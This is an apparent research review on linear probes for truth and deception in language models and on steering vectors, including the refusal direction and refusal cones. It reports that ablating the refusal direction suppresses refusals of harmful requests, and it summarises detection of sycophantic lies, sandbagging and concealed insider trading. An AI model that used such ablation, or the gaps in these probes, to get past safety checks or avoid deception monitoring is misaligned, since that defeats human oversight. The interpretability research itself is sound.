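Azizian and colleagues also trained sparse probes, using a penalty that sets most weights to zero. These probes were about as accurate as the ordinary ones, but for most pairs of datasets, the activation coordinates they used overlapped by less than 15%. For TriviaQA and Natural Questions, the overlap was more than 30%. Low overlap doesn't necessarily mean that the datasets have separate signals. When several coordinates carry the same signal, the penalty tends to keep one and discard the others, and small differences between samples can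 determine which one it keeps. Sparse probes trained on two halves of a single dataset might therefore also have little overlap.

The transfer failures are harder to dismiss. A probe trained on six of the datasets did substantially worse on the seventh than the seventh's own probe, whichever dataset the team left out. The team also used labels from the seventh dataset to find the best weighted sum of the six existing probes, but this fell short too. Replacing the linear probe with a mixture of 16 small neural networks didn't help.

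Some signal still transferred between datasets. In a separate test of how to set thresholds, probes trained on six datasets accepted an average of 52% of the correct answers and 34% of the wrong ones in the seventh. If the datasets shared no signal, these rates should be about equal. The results varied widely, and in the worst fifth of cases the probes accepted at least 69% of the wrong answers.

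### Truth of a statement and correctness of an answer

Bao and colleagues mostly probe for whether a given statement is true, while Azizian and colleagues probe for whether the model's own answer is correct. Whether the model answers correctly depends on what it knows and how hard the question is. If the dataset has only one answer per question, a probe can do well by detecting hard questions or signs of uncertainty, without detecting whether the answer is true. The signs of difficulty probably differ between arithmetic and biology, so we should expect such a probe to transfer badly between them.

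Two experiments applied directions extracted from given texts to model-generated answers. Bao and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each trivia question, and 55.3% of all the answers were correct. When they kept only the answers that their statement probe classified as true, 64.1% were correct. Based on their figures, the probe accepted about 93% of the correct answers and 65% of the wrong ones.

In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) had a model generate five answers to each trivia question and used a direction to choose one. The chosen answers were correct 35.3% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the model's default answer. Always choosing the best of the five would have given 46.7%. Armstrong and colleagues attribute this to the format, because they had extracted the direction from short answers and the model generated full sentences. But choosing among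 answers to one question is also harder than filtering answers to many questions, where a filter can improve accuracy simply by rejecting the answers to hard questions.

The main experiment by Armstrong and colleagues uses only given answers, so it tests whether low cosines between tasks occur only with the model's own answers. For each multiple-choice question, they subtracted the average activation for the wrong answers from the activation for the correct one, then averaged the differences over 50 questions. They did this for ARC-Challenge (science questions), MMLU biology and TruthfulQA. Across five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, no cosine between two datasets exceeded about 0.31, and most were below 0.17 in absolute value.

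Armstrong and colleagues conclude that models represent different kinds of correctness in independent subspaces, but directions estimated from 50 questions contain a lot of noise. The paper measures a direction's consistency by dividing the length of the average difference by the typical standard deviation of one coordinate. For ARC-Challenge, this ratio was 8.1 to 14.9, depending on the model, but pure noise would give about $\sqrt{d/50}$, or 5.5 to 9.1 for these models. The reliability of the directions is therefore at most about 0.35 to 0.68. The biology directions are probably noisier, because MMLU provides only 10 to 30 validation questions per subject.

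The transfer results help to separate noise from real differences. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with choosing the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability:

| Direction | Test dataset | Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | MMLU biology | +20.4 | +19.7 | +5.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | MMLU world history | +13.5 | +22.4 | +6.8 |
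| ARC-Challenge | TruthfulQA | +4.8 | +12.9 | +8.6 |
| TruthfulQA | TruthfulQA | +41.5 | +38.1 | +44.9 |

On MMLU biology, the ARC-Challenge direction worked better than the biology direction, which added 7.7 points in Gemma and nothing in Qwen. The low cosine between the two is therefore at least partly due to a poor estimate of the biology direction. The difference between the ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA directions looks more real. The TruthfulQA direction added about 40 points on its own dataset, and its cosine with the ARC-Challenge direction in Qwen-2.5-1.5B was −0.016, far below what noise alone would give. But the TruthfulQA direction may not represent truth. Many false answers in TruthfulQA are confident misconceptions, so the direction could partly track caution or wording.

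### Instructions and difficulty

Even for the truth of given statements alone, transfer depends on what the prompt asks. Poulis and colleagues compared plain statements with the same statements after the question "Is the following correct?" For simple facts about cities, the probes from these two versions were almost perpendicular, while probes from different wordings of the question were closely aligned. When the plain-statement probes were tested on the versions with the question, AUROC dropped sharply at some layers for simple facts, but the arithmetic probes were more robust.

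Asking the question also improved transfer from arithmetic to facts. At layer 25, a probe trained on equations with one operation, such as 37 + 15 = 52, had an average AUROC of 0.96 on factual statements without the question and 1.00 with it. A probe trained on equations with two operations transferred weakly without the question but reached 0.96 with it. Equations and statements about cities share almost no vocabulary, so these results are good evidence for a shared signal. But the signal might be the model's upcoming "yes" or "no" rather than truth itself, since the prompt asks for a judgment and ends with "Answer:".

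Probes transferred less well when statements took more steps to check. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on lists of five reached 0.82. A probe could therefore detect whether the five-city statements were true, but not by using the direction learned from two-city lists.

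Results for arithmetic with three operations are harder to interpret. Probes trained on two operations stayed below 0.65 on these equations, but with the question "Is the following correct?", even a probe trained on three operations reached only 0.59. Transfer may have been poor because the model hadn't computed whether the equations were correct. The harder statements are also longer, so length might contribute to the failures.

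### A spectrum from general to specific

Ying and colleagues argue that general and specific truth directions coexist, and that a probe trained on one dataset can mix them. They tested this with definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical truths, and also built two datasets of unusual lies.

In the sycophancy dataset, Llama-3.3-70B first answered science and mathematics questions without any context. It then answered them again after a user claimed expertise and suggested an answer. An answer counted as a lie if the model abandoned its original answer to agree with the user. In the honest examples, the user suggested the answer the model had already given, so the model agreed with the user in both the honest and the dishonest examples.

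In the expectation-inverted dataset, the prompt was "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world." Ying and colleagues labelled true statements as lies here, because a true statement violates the user's expectation.

Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own dataset, and probes trained on the five types of truth transferred well among those types. But probes trained on these five types had AUROCs of only about 0.55 on the two datasets of unusual lies. The expectation-inverted probe had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five types. Its training labels reversed literal truth, so reversing its scores makes it a modest truth detector, with an AUROC of about 0.72.

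Post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, may explain some of the failure on sycophancy. Probes trained on types of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in both the 70B and 8B Llama models before post-training, but 0.62 and 0.59, respectively, after it. Ying and colleagues found a similar change in alignment between probes in two Qwen models, but only with a stronger penalty on the probe weights.

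The team looked for general and specific directions by repeatedly training a probe, removing its direction from the activations and training another. They first extracted five directions from all the datasets together. The first of these was 85% accurate on logical statements, 100% accurate on a test about concealing insider trading, and somewhere in between on the other datasets. They then removed directions shared by smaller groups of datasets, and finally extracted four directions from each dataset alone. These worked well on the dataset they came from but were close to chance on the others.

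This shows that each dataset contains information that separates its own true and false examples but not those in other datasets. Some of that information may have little to do with truth. For example, a language model wrote most of the statements, and a pattern in how it made fictional claims false could yield a direction that works only on fiction.

A second experiment used LEACE, a method that removes the information a linear probe could use to predict a label while changing the activations as little as possible. Ying and colleagues erased one type of truth at a time and retrained the probes. Probes for the remaining types still worked perfectly on their own datasets, but some no longer transferred to particular other types. Erasing one type should have ruined the probes for the others if all five types relied on one direction, and should have left transfer among the remaining types intact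 if each type had its own. The results fit neither case and suggest that different groups of datasets share different signals.

The spectrum hypothesis fits most of the earlier results. Bao and colleagues found transfer between datasets that rely heavily on shared signals, and Azizian and colleagues found failures where specific signals dominate. But the hypothesis is hard to disprove, because it fits almost any pattern of transfer unless we can predict in advance which datasets will share a signal.

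### What a jointly trained probe can show

Ying and colleagues also trained one probe on the five types of truth and both kinds of unusual lie. The probe performed about as well on each dataset as the best single-dataset probe, which they take as confirmation that domain-general directions exist. It is confirmation in the sense that a single direction classifies examples from every dataset, but this could happen without the model having one general truth variable.

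Suppose there are seven datasets, and truth shifts a different coordinate in each, by 6 standard deviations. There is nothing general in this model, and each probe is useless on the other datasets. But the sum of the seven probes still works on all of them, because each dataset shifts one of its coordinates and the other six only add noise. Now suppose that truth also shifts a shared coordinate by 2 standard deviations in every dataset. The expected AUROCs are:

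| Training data | Test data | Separate coordinates only | With a shared coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dataset | The same dataset | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One dataset | Another dataset | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| All seven | Any of the seven | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Six | The seventh | 0.50 | 0.81 |

Training on all seven datasets barely distinguishes the two cases. Testing on a dataset left out of training distinguishes them clearly.

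Azizian and colleagues found that a probe trained on all seven datasets performed about as well as the sum of the seven separate probes, as we would expect if the joint probe mostly combined separate signals. Probes tested on left-out datasets did worse than each dataset's own probe, but this alone doesn't rule out a shared signal. With the shared coordinate in the example, the AUROC also falls, from 1.00 to 0.81.

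Ying and colleagues' joint probe did well on honesty benchmarks that weren't among its training datasets, so at least some of what it learned is useful beyond those datasets. But probes for single types of truth already transferred to some of those benchmarks, and the joint probe was trained on labelled examples of the sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies on which the single-type probes failed. Ying and colleagues suggest that general directions may be superpositions of specific ones.

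The joint probe has to score true statements as honest in most datasets but as dishonest in the expectation-inverted examples, which follow an instruction to be a dishonest person. A direction that detected only literal truth would rank one of these groups backwards. The joint probe may instead detect whether a statement fits what the user expects, or it may add a separate signal for the inverted examples that outweighs the one for literal truth.

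Training on more datasets could help isolate a weak shared signal. According to Ying and colleagues, Junteng Liu and colleagues (2024) found that single-dataset probes lost about 25% in accuracy on other tasks, while training on more than 40 datasets gave robust transfer. In the earlier model of a shared vector plus a remainder, suppose each direction has a cosine of only 0.2 with the shared vector. Averaging six directions raises the cosine to 0.45, and averaging 40 raises it to 0.79. A signal too weak to find with six datasets might be usable with 40. However, a larger collection is also more likely to contain data that resembles the test dataset.

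### Separate probes for kinds of deception

Lies can differ in their content and in the intention behind them. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* separates the two by training probes in Gemma 2 9B on factual statements preceded by an instruction to be honest or dishonest. The probes used only the activations before the last five tokens, so that they would depend on the instruction rather than on whether the statement turned out to be true. Across 2,000 probes, the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC on deception benchmarks, and the choice of facts explained 2.5%.

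The researchers wrote instructions for 16 kinds of deception, including evasion, exaggeration and forgery, and generated a test dataset for each. Only half of the probes ranked in the top three on the dataset for their own kind of deception, though each should have ranked first if every kind had an entirely separate signal. The probes were still somewhat specific, since the probe for a given kind beat a general deception probe in 12 of the 16 cases. But on several datasets, many of the probes did well.

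The probes' scores also suggest shared signals. For six kinds of deception, including evasion, exaggeration, forgery and white lies, the correlations between scores were 0.84 to 0.97. A second group, which included bluffing, concealment and outright lies, had correlations of 0.52 to 0.90, and the probe for counterfeiting formed its own group. Like the Mahalanobis cosine, these correlations compare scores, so they don't show the ordinary cosines between the directions. They also pool answers from different benchmarks, so two probes' scores could correlate because both probes score some benchmarks higher than others, even if they disagree about which answers within a benchmark are deceptive.

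On ten existing benchmarks, the general deception probe had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single alternative reached 0.721, and choosing the best specialised probe for each benchmark raised the average to 0.797. This last average is somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the probes after seeing the results. The probe that scored best on half of a benchmark also came first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. Probes trained on the benchmarks themselves reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the activations for those nine contained almost all the information needed to detect the deception. The instruction probes recovered only part of that information.

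Transfer may also depend on the model. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported AUROCs above 0.96 for an instruction probe on benchmarks that included insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test). A probe using the same pair of instructions in Gemma 2 9B had an AUROC of only 0.518 on sandbagging.

*Rift* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that the signal is shared across languages and even across model families. Activations from different models have no common axes, so the researchers replaced each activation with its cosine similarities to the activations for 48 neutral prompts. This allowed them to train a probe on one model and test it on another. Transfer between different ways of eliciting deception within a model family averaged 0.873. Transfer between languages persisted when the researchers matched text lengths, but transfer between families was less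 robust to this control, so the transfer between families may partly reflect differences in length.

Directions for machine-generated text seem to agree more consistently than those for truth or deception. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) compares the directions from the average human text to the average machine text in subsets of DetectRL, a benchmark for detecting such text. Most of these directions are broadly similar, although the subsets differ in length, style and attempts to evade detection. Texts from Reddit differ the most. The comparison uses a projection onto a few directions of high variation, which can make the alignment look closer than it is in the full space.

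## Different vectors with the same steering effect

Several of the experiments above found directions that were far apart but steered about equally well, such as Moskvoretskii and colleagues' three vectors for evil. One possible reason is that the model's later layers respond to only part of each vector, and the vectors differ mainly in the rest.

### The null-space argument

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, turn this idea into a formal argument. Let $o(h)$ be the list of logits, the scores that the model gives to each possible next token, when the activation at the steering layer is $h$. The Jacobian $J$ is the matrix that records how much each logit changes per unit change in each coordinate of $h$. For a small steering vector $v$,

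$$o(h+v) \approx o(h) + Jv .$$

If $Jv_0 = 0$, then $J(v+v_0) = Jv$, so $v$ and $v+v_0$ have the same effect on the output. All such vectors $v_0$ make up the null space of $J$.

Two steering vectors can point in nearly opposite directions and still act through the same component. Suppose activations have two coordinates and the output depends only on the first. The vectors (1, 3) and (1, −3) have a cosine of −0.8, but adding either one raises the output by 1 because both contain the component (1, 0) and differ only in the second coordinate.

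Venkatesh and Kurapath conclude that a vector's steering effect can't show that the vector represents a concept, because infinitely many other vectors would have the same effect.

### Testing the argument on two models

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, they computed $v$, the difference in means over 50 pairs of prompts at the middle layer. They then steered with $v$ and with alternatives to it, and used classifiers to score the outputs for the trait. They report the results as Cohen's $d$, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, and treat an absolute value below 0.2 as equivalence.

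| Alternative to $v$ | Absolute Cohen's $d$ |
|---|---|
| $v$ plus a random perpendicular unit vector, average of 10 | 0.06–0.19 |
| The same, average of 50 | 0.08–0.29 |
| First principal component of the same activations | 0.01–0.25 |

The principal components had cosines between −0.54 and +0.32 with $v$, so they were clearly different vectors. All ten differences in effect were below 0.27, but two exceeded the paper's threshold of 0.2.

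The random unit vectors are a weak test because the paper doesn't give the length of $v$. If $v$ has length 10, adding a perpendicular unit vector gives a vector whose cosine similarity with $v$ is 0.995, so we would expect the two to steer alike whether or not $J$ has a null space.

A small difference between two vectors' effects also means little unless each effect is substantial. Two vectors that do nothing would have a Cohen's $d$ of 0 between them. If $v$ raises a trait by 0.3 standard deviations over the unsteered model, a difference of 0.2 is two thirds of that effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath report that steering works reliably, but they only plot the scores against steering strength and don't tabulate the change from the unsteered baseline.

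The signs of the principal components give some reason for doubt. The cosine between a principal component and $v$ is negative exactly when the prompts that express the trait score lower along the component, on average, than the contrasting prompts. The cosine was negative in three of the ten cases, so we might expect adding those components to reduce the trait. But their effects differed from those of $v$ by less than 0.2. The simplest explanation is that neither vector changed the trait much in those cases, though the component and $v$ may also share a part that affects the output.

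With 100 independent outputs per vector, Cohen's $d$ has a standard error of about 0.14, so noise alone would give an average absolute value of 0.11. The averages for the random unit vectors were 0.12 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, so those vectors made no detectable difference. But if the comparison with principal components also used 100 outputs per vector, its largest value, 0.25, has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.03 to 0.53, which includes both no difference and a moderately large one.

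In a further test on several kinds of prompt, Cohen's $d$ reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to greater variance in the classifiers' scores for these traits. However, Cohen's $d$ divides by the standard deviation, so greater variance should normally make it smaller.

### Whether the null space exists

The null space of $J$ may contain only the zero vector, because $J$ has far more rows than columns. These models have vocabularies of at least 50,000 tokens and only 2,048 or 4,096 activation coordinates. The Jacobian also changes with the prompt, so a vector that has no effect on any prompt's output would have to lie in the null space for every prompt.

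Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that the rank of $J$ could be as high as the number of coordinates, but argue that most directions have almost no effect in practice. As evidence, they measured how many dimensions the activations vary along over 200 prompts, and found 57 to 63 in Llama and 116 to 139 in Qwen. If each prompt contributes one activation, though, 200 prompts can't reveal more than 199 dimensions of variation, so the method would have classed at least 95% of Llama's dimensions as inert whatever the model was like. The directions along which activations vary may also differ from the directions that affect the output, and they say that they don't directly verify the connection.

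The paper's appendix reports a more direct test, which added a random perpendicular vector as long as $v$ and measured how far the logits moved. A vector in the null space would not have moved them at all. The random vector moved them 85% to 105% as far as $v$ did in Qwen, and 54% to 84% as far in Llama.

A weaker version of the argument still holds if we replace the logits with the trait score, which is a single number. Adding a small vector $v$ changes the score by about $g^\top v$, where $g$ is the vector of the score's sensitivities to each coordinate. Small vectors perpendicular to $g$ therefore leave the score almost unchanged, and in a 4,096-dimensional space the vectors perpendicular to $g$ form a 4,095-dimensional subspace. Two small vectors with the same effect on the score must have about the same component along $g$, but they can differ by any small vector in that subspace.

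This version also explains why adding a random vector hardly affects the trait even when it changes the logits a lot. A random vector typically has a cosine of only 0.016 with $g$. If $v$ has a cosine of 0.3 with $g$, adding a random vector of the same length changes $v$'s effect on the trait by about 5%.

So Venkatesh and Kurapath are right that an average trait score can't single out one steering vector. The full output might, since logits on many prompts contain far more information than one score. Their experiments also don't settle whether different extraction methods produce vectors with equivalent effects.

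### Vectors trained to change the output

Vectors made by gradient descent provide better evidence on that last point. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* compares two such vectors with the contrastive and synthetic differences in means described earlier. The models answered multiple-choice questions that included a cue pointing to a wrong answer, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured it. Steering was meant to make the models mention the cue in their reasoning.

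The contrastive vector came from the model's own reasoning, with and without a mention of the cue, and the synthetic vector came from templated text. The researchers trained the other two vectors to make the model more likely to produce chosen sentences. One set of sentences mentioned the specific cue, while the other was a general resolution to consider the hints in the problem. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the cosines were:

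| Model | Contrastive and synthetic | Trained and difference in means (largest absolute value) | The two trained vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 4B | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.39 |
| Qwen-3.5 9B | −0.01 | 0.04 | 0.23 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.43 |

The trained vectors were almost exactly perpendicular to the differences in means in all three models. On MMLU questions, all four methods raised Gemma-3 12B's rate of mentioning the cue by 24 to 28 percentage points. The paper concludes that similar behaviour doesn't imply a shared direction.

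That is probably right, but the cosines and the clearest effects come from different datasets. On GPQA, where the team measured the cosines, the contrastive vector raised the rate in Gemma-3 12B by only 6 points, with a 90% confidence interval of ±9. Steering didn't work reliably in the two smaller models, so the cosine of −0.01 in Qwen doesn't show that perpendicular vectors can be equally effective. The MMLU vectors were probably perpendicular too, since the pattern held in every model, but the paper reports no cosines between methods for them.

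A ceiling may also partly explain the similar effects on MMLU. Gemma-3 12B already mentioned the cue 62% of the time, so no method could add more than 38 points. The effect also depended much more on the test dataset than on the vector. When a vector built on one dataset was applied to another, its effect correlated at 0.97 with the effect of the test dataset's own vector, but at only 0.22 with its effect on the dataset it came from. Some datasets may simply be easy to shift. Steering with random vectors of the same length would show how much of the effect is specific to these four vectors.

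Near-zero cosines between trained and extracted vectors have turned up elsewhere:

- Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, trained vectors that let Gemma 3 12B treat a meaningless codename as a particular function, such as division by four. The obvious alternative is to subtract the activation on the codename from the activation on the real function's name. This also worked in early layers, but had a very low cosine with the trained vector. Training again from a different random seed gave yet another vector, with a low cosine to the first.

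- *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (2026) compares vectors extracted from an author's writing with vectors produced by a trained predictor. Their average cosine was between −0.03 and −0.05 at each of three layers, yet they imitated the author's style about equally well. Both kinds were 18% to 36% as long as the activations they modified, so neither was a trivial addition.

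By contrast, Herbster and colleagues found that a logistic probe and the difference in means gave similar steering vectors. Both methods are fitted to existing activations, so features of those activations constrain them in similar ways. Gradient descent on the output has no such constraint. It usually starts from an arbitrary vector and, under the linear approximation, leaves unchanged any part of that vector that doesn't affect the training objective. Two training runs can therefore end with the same useful component but different remnants of their starting vectors, which would explain the low cosines between seeds.

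The vectors from different runs may instead contain separate components that each produce the behaviour. Averaging the vectors can help distinguish between these possibilities. If the vectors share a useful component and the response is linear, their average should still produce the behaviour.

### Hundreds of vectors that write code

In the informal experiment *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors*, Jacob G-W (2024) started with a vector added at layer 8 that made Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, a small model, answer ordinary requests in Python. Jacob G-W then trained a second vector to have the same effect on the activations at layer 16, while keeping it perpendicular to the first. Each further vector had to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones. This produced more than 800 vectors, most of which made the model write code, though later ones mostly led to refusals.

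The null-space argument can explain this only if vectors nearly perpendicular to the useful direction can still steer the model. If $n$ mutually perpendicular vectors all have a cosine of $c$ with that direction, $nc^2$ can't exceed 1, so for 800 vectors $c$ is at most 0.035. Such small components could be enough if the vectors were long. The new vectors were about 20 units long, compared with 7 for the original, and the ones that Jacob G-W tried stopped working when shortened to 7.

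However, the average of the first 20 vectors produced a refusal, although under the linear account it should have kept the shared component and produced code. When Jacob G-W multiplied such averages by $\sqrt{n}$, which restores the length of a single vector, they produced code. The total length therefore mattered as well as any shared component, so the response can't have been linear.

The explanation that there is a single useful direction has a second problem. In a space of 2,048 dimensions, more than 5% of random vectors have a cosine above 0.035 with any given direction. If the explanation were correct, at least one in twenty random vectors of the same length as the trained ones should have made the model write code, which would have been easy to check.

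The experiment used one small model, now well out of date, and the evidence came mainly from outputs on a single prompt. It still shows that hundreds of perpendicular vectors can produce the same kind of output, though the reason is unclear.

### How later layers bring different vectors together

Different steering vectors converge on the same effect partly because of linear operations in the model. An attention head, the part of a layer that moves information between tokens, takes in activations through matrices whose rank is much lower than the dimension of the activation space. Each head therefore has a large null space, even if the model as a whole has none. If the difference between two steering vectors lies in a head's null space, they have the same direct effect on that head.

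Nonlinear layers can also respond in the same way to perpendicular vectors. Suppose a later layer makes the model write code whenever the change within a certain group of coordinates has a length above 4. The vectors (5, 0) and (0, 5) both trigger this behavior. Their average, (2.5, 2.5), doesn't, because its length is only about 3.5, but multiplying the average by $\sqrt{2}$ brings the length back to 5 and triggers the behavior again. A real model is more complicated, but Jacob G-W found this pattern.

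The effects of different vectors can also converge in a third way, during generation. Each new token depends on the tokens before it, so if a steering vector makes the model begin a reply with a line of Python, further Python becomes more likely. Two vectors need only produce the same first few tokens for the rest of the reply to look similar.

In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) traced how three steering vectors for refusal affect later layers. One vector was a difference in means, and the other two came from different training methods. The cosine similarities between them were only 0.10 to 0.42. For each vector, they looked for a circuit, a small set of connections between model components that accounts for most of the steering effect. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, the circuits for different vectors overlapped by about 90%. A circuit found with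 one vector also accounted for most of the effect of the others, while random circuits twice as large accounted for less than 10%.

This shows that the vectors use the same connections, but doesn't show whether they use the same component. Cosines of 0.10 to 0.42 are well above chance in these models, so the vectors have something in common. Cheng and colleagues also kept only the coordinates with the largest effect per unit of steering, and found that the three vectors shared more of these than chance would predict. Some overlap is built into this method. In a linear model, each coordinate would have the same effect per unit for every steering vector, so the method would select the same coordinates for all of them.

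Finding many equivalent steering vectors for one behaviour doesn't guarantee that another behaviour has them too. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) studies vectors trained by reinforcement learning to improve a model's reasoning. The researchers trained replacements at layers 14 and 15 that had to be perpendicular to the original, and neither performed as well. Reasoning may depend on fewer components than writing code does, or a longer search might have found a better vector.

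### Equal averages and different side effects

Vectors with the same average effect can work on different prompts, because the sensitivity $g$ depends on the prompt. Suppose $g$ is (1, 1) for one prompt and (1, −1) for another. The vector (1, 1) raises the trait by 2 on the first prompt and has no effect on the second, while (1, −1) raises it by 2 only on the second. The vectors are perpendicular, yet both have an average effect of 1 across the two prompts.

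Braun's steering vectors for different prompt formats had similar average effects but often different effects on individual questions. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), steering had the opposite of the intended effect on around half of the questions for the six behaviours hardest to steer.

The faithfulness vectors also had mixed effects on individual questions. On GPQA with the Stanford cue, the contrastive vector made Gemma-3 12B mention the cue in 22% of all questions where it previously hadn't, but removed the mention in another 16%, for a net gain of 6 points. A vector that added mentions in 6% of questions and removed none would have the same average effect but be far more predictable. The contrastive vector was much more consistent on MMLU, where it added mentions in 29% of questions and removed them in 3%.

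Two vectors with the same steering effect can also have different side effects. A vector's component perpendicular to $g$ doesn't change the target trait, but it can change other properties of the output, such as accuracy or fluency. Some of Jacob G-W's code-writing vectors produced tidy Python, some JavaScript and some barely coherent fragments. The faithfulness study found that steering made looping or incoherent reasoning 2 to 3 percentage points more common on average. In Gemma-3 12B on MMLU, the contrastive vector raised mentions of the cue by 26 points and reduced accuracy by 7. Another vector with the same effect on mentions might leave accuracy unchanged or reduce it more.

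## Whether a concept occupies a direction, a cone or a subspace

If hundreds of perpendicular vectors can make a model write code, a single direction may be the wrong description of a concept. Researchers have proposed two alternatives. A concept cone has several perpendicular basis directions $b_1, \dots, b_n$ and contains every combination $\lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_n b_n$ in which no $\lambda_i$ is negative and at least one is positive. A concept subspace contains the combinations with negative coefficients as well. The three structures predict different results from interventions:

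| Structure | Adding a vector | Ablation | Reversing the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction $u$ | Only the component along $u$ matters | Removing $u$ is enough | Weakens the concept |
| Cone | Any vector in the cone strengthens the concept | Removing any one vector in the cone weakens it | Weakens the concept, but mixed signs such as $b_1 - b_2$ could do anything |
| Subspace | Different vectors may change different aspects | Only removing every basis direction is enough | Stays in the subspace and reverses the effect |

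The vectors in a subspace can't all strengthen the concept, because the subspace also contains the negative of each one. Researchers who want a region where every vector strengthens the concept therefore look for cones.

Addition is a much weaker test than ablation of whether a vector matches the direction a model uses. Suppose the model uses only the activation's component along $u$, and we intervene with a unit vector $v$ whose cosine with $u$ is $c$. Adding $v$ at length $L$ raises that component by $cL$, so a poorly aligned vector works as well as $u$ if we make it longer. Ablating $v$ removes only a share $c^2$ of the component, provided the activation has no component along the part of $v$ orthogonal to $u$, and we can't compensate by increasing the strength. With $c = 0.5$, doubling the length gives the full effect of $u$, but ablation leaves 75% of the component in place.

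### Counting perpendicular probes

One could try to measure a concept's dimension by training a probe, removing its direction, training another, and counting how many probes work. An early experiment did this for truth in UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, using probes trained without labels. Average accuracy fell only slightly over 20 mutually perpendicular probes, which might suggest that truth has at least 20 dimensions.

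The count doesn't measure dimension. In the earlier example of redundant coordinates, where the class means differ by (4, 4), removing either axis leaves a probe on the other 97.7% accurate. But the means differ along only one direction, (1, 1). Removing that direction instead gives both classes the same mean, so a linear probe can no longer separate them.

The same thing can happen with any number of probes. If the activations vary equally in all directions and the class means differ by $\delta$, we can choose $n$ perpendicular directions that each have a cosine of $1/\sqrt{n}$ with $\delta$, and therefore an SNR of $\lVert\delta\rVert/\sqrt{n}$. With $\lVert\delta\rVert = 20$, twenty perpendicular probes can each be 98.7% accurate, and with $\lVert\delta\rVert = 6$, they can each be 75% accurate. The number of good probes therefore depends on how far apart the classes are. Each probe in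 a long series captures only part of $\delta$, because if one were fully aligned with $\delta$, the class means would not differ in any perpendicular direction.

UnifiedQA behaved much like the example. Removing the first probe's direction lowered accuracy only from 92% to 91%, but removing the difference in means left both labelled and unlabelled probes at about 50%.

*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proved that no linear predictor can do better than a constant guess, under any convex loss such as that of logistic regression, if and only if every class has the same mean activation. An edit of the form $h' = Ph + b$ makes the means equal exactly when $P$ maps to zero every direction along which they differ. With two classes, the means differ only along $\delta$, so ablating a single direction works only if that direction is $\delta$.

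The theorem also rules out the opposite inference, that a concept must be one-dimensional because removing one direction stops every linear probe from detecting it. Removing one direction is enough for any yes-or-no label on a single dataset, even if the model represents the concept in 50 separate coordinates. Several stimulus sets provide more evidence, because we can compute the difference in means for each and estimate how many dimensions those vectors span beyond what sampling noise would produce. Some of those dimensions may still come from the texts rather than the concept.

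Many edits satisfy the condition, and LEACE is the one that changes the activations least. For two classes, it simplifies to

$$h' = h - \frac{w^\top(h-\mu)}{w^\top\delta}\,\delta, \qquad w = \Sigma^{-1}\delta,$$

where $\mu$ is the average activation. The edit reads the concept with Fisher's discriminant, $w$, and subtracts along the difference in means, $\delta$. When the activations have zero mean and identity covariance, the two coincide, and LEACE becomes ordinary ablation, as *MidSteer* (2026) proves.

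Equalizing the mean activations of texts with and without a concept doesn't remove all the information about it. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that nonlinear probes may still recover it, and a model's later layers are nonlinear too. A linear score can also still rank examples well. Suppose every text without the concept scores 0, while 90% of texts with it score 1 and the other 10% score −9. Both averages are 0, but the AUROC is 0.90.

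### From one refusal direction to a cone

Researchers have studied the geometry of refusal more closely than that of most other concepts. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues argued that a single direction controls refusal. They computed it as the difference between a model's mean activations on harmful and harmless requests. Adding this direction made models refuse harmless requests, and ablating it suppressed their refusals of harmful ones. Both results are consistent with a single direction, but they don't rule out other directions with the same effects.

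Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used gradient descent to look for other refusal directions. Adding more of a direction had to make refusal more likely, and ablating it had to suppress refusals of harmful requests without changing the model's answers to harmless ones. They then searched for cones in which every direction met both conditions, where a cone consists of all the non-negative combinations of a set of perpendicular basis vectors. They found such cones with up to five dimensions in every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families.

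The vectors in a cone did not all work equally well. When Wollschläger and colleagues drew 256 vectors from each cone, the weakest ones got much worse as the cone's number of dimensions rose. The basis vectors, which form the cone's edges, tended to fail first. Performance declined faster in the smaller Qwen models, perhaps because their activation spaces have less room for distinct directions (1,536 dimensions in the 1.5B model and 5,120 in the 14B model).

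Vectors from one cone also seemed to work on somewhat different prompts. When Wollschläger and colleagues made several attempts to change Gemma 2 2B's response, using a different vector from the cone each time worked better than using a single vector and resampling the output. The advantage disappeared when they allowed many attempts.

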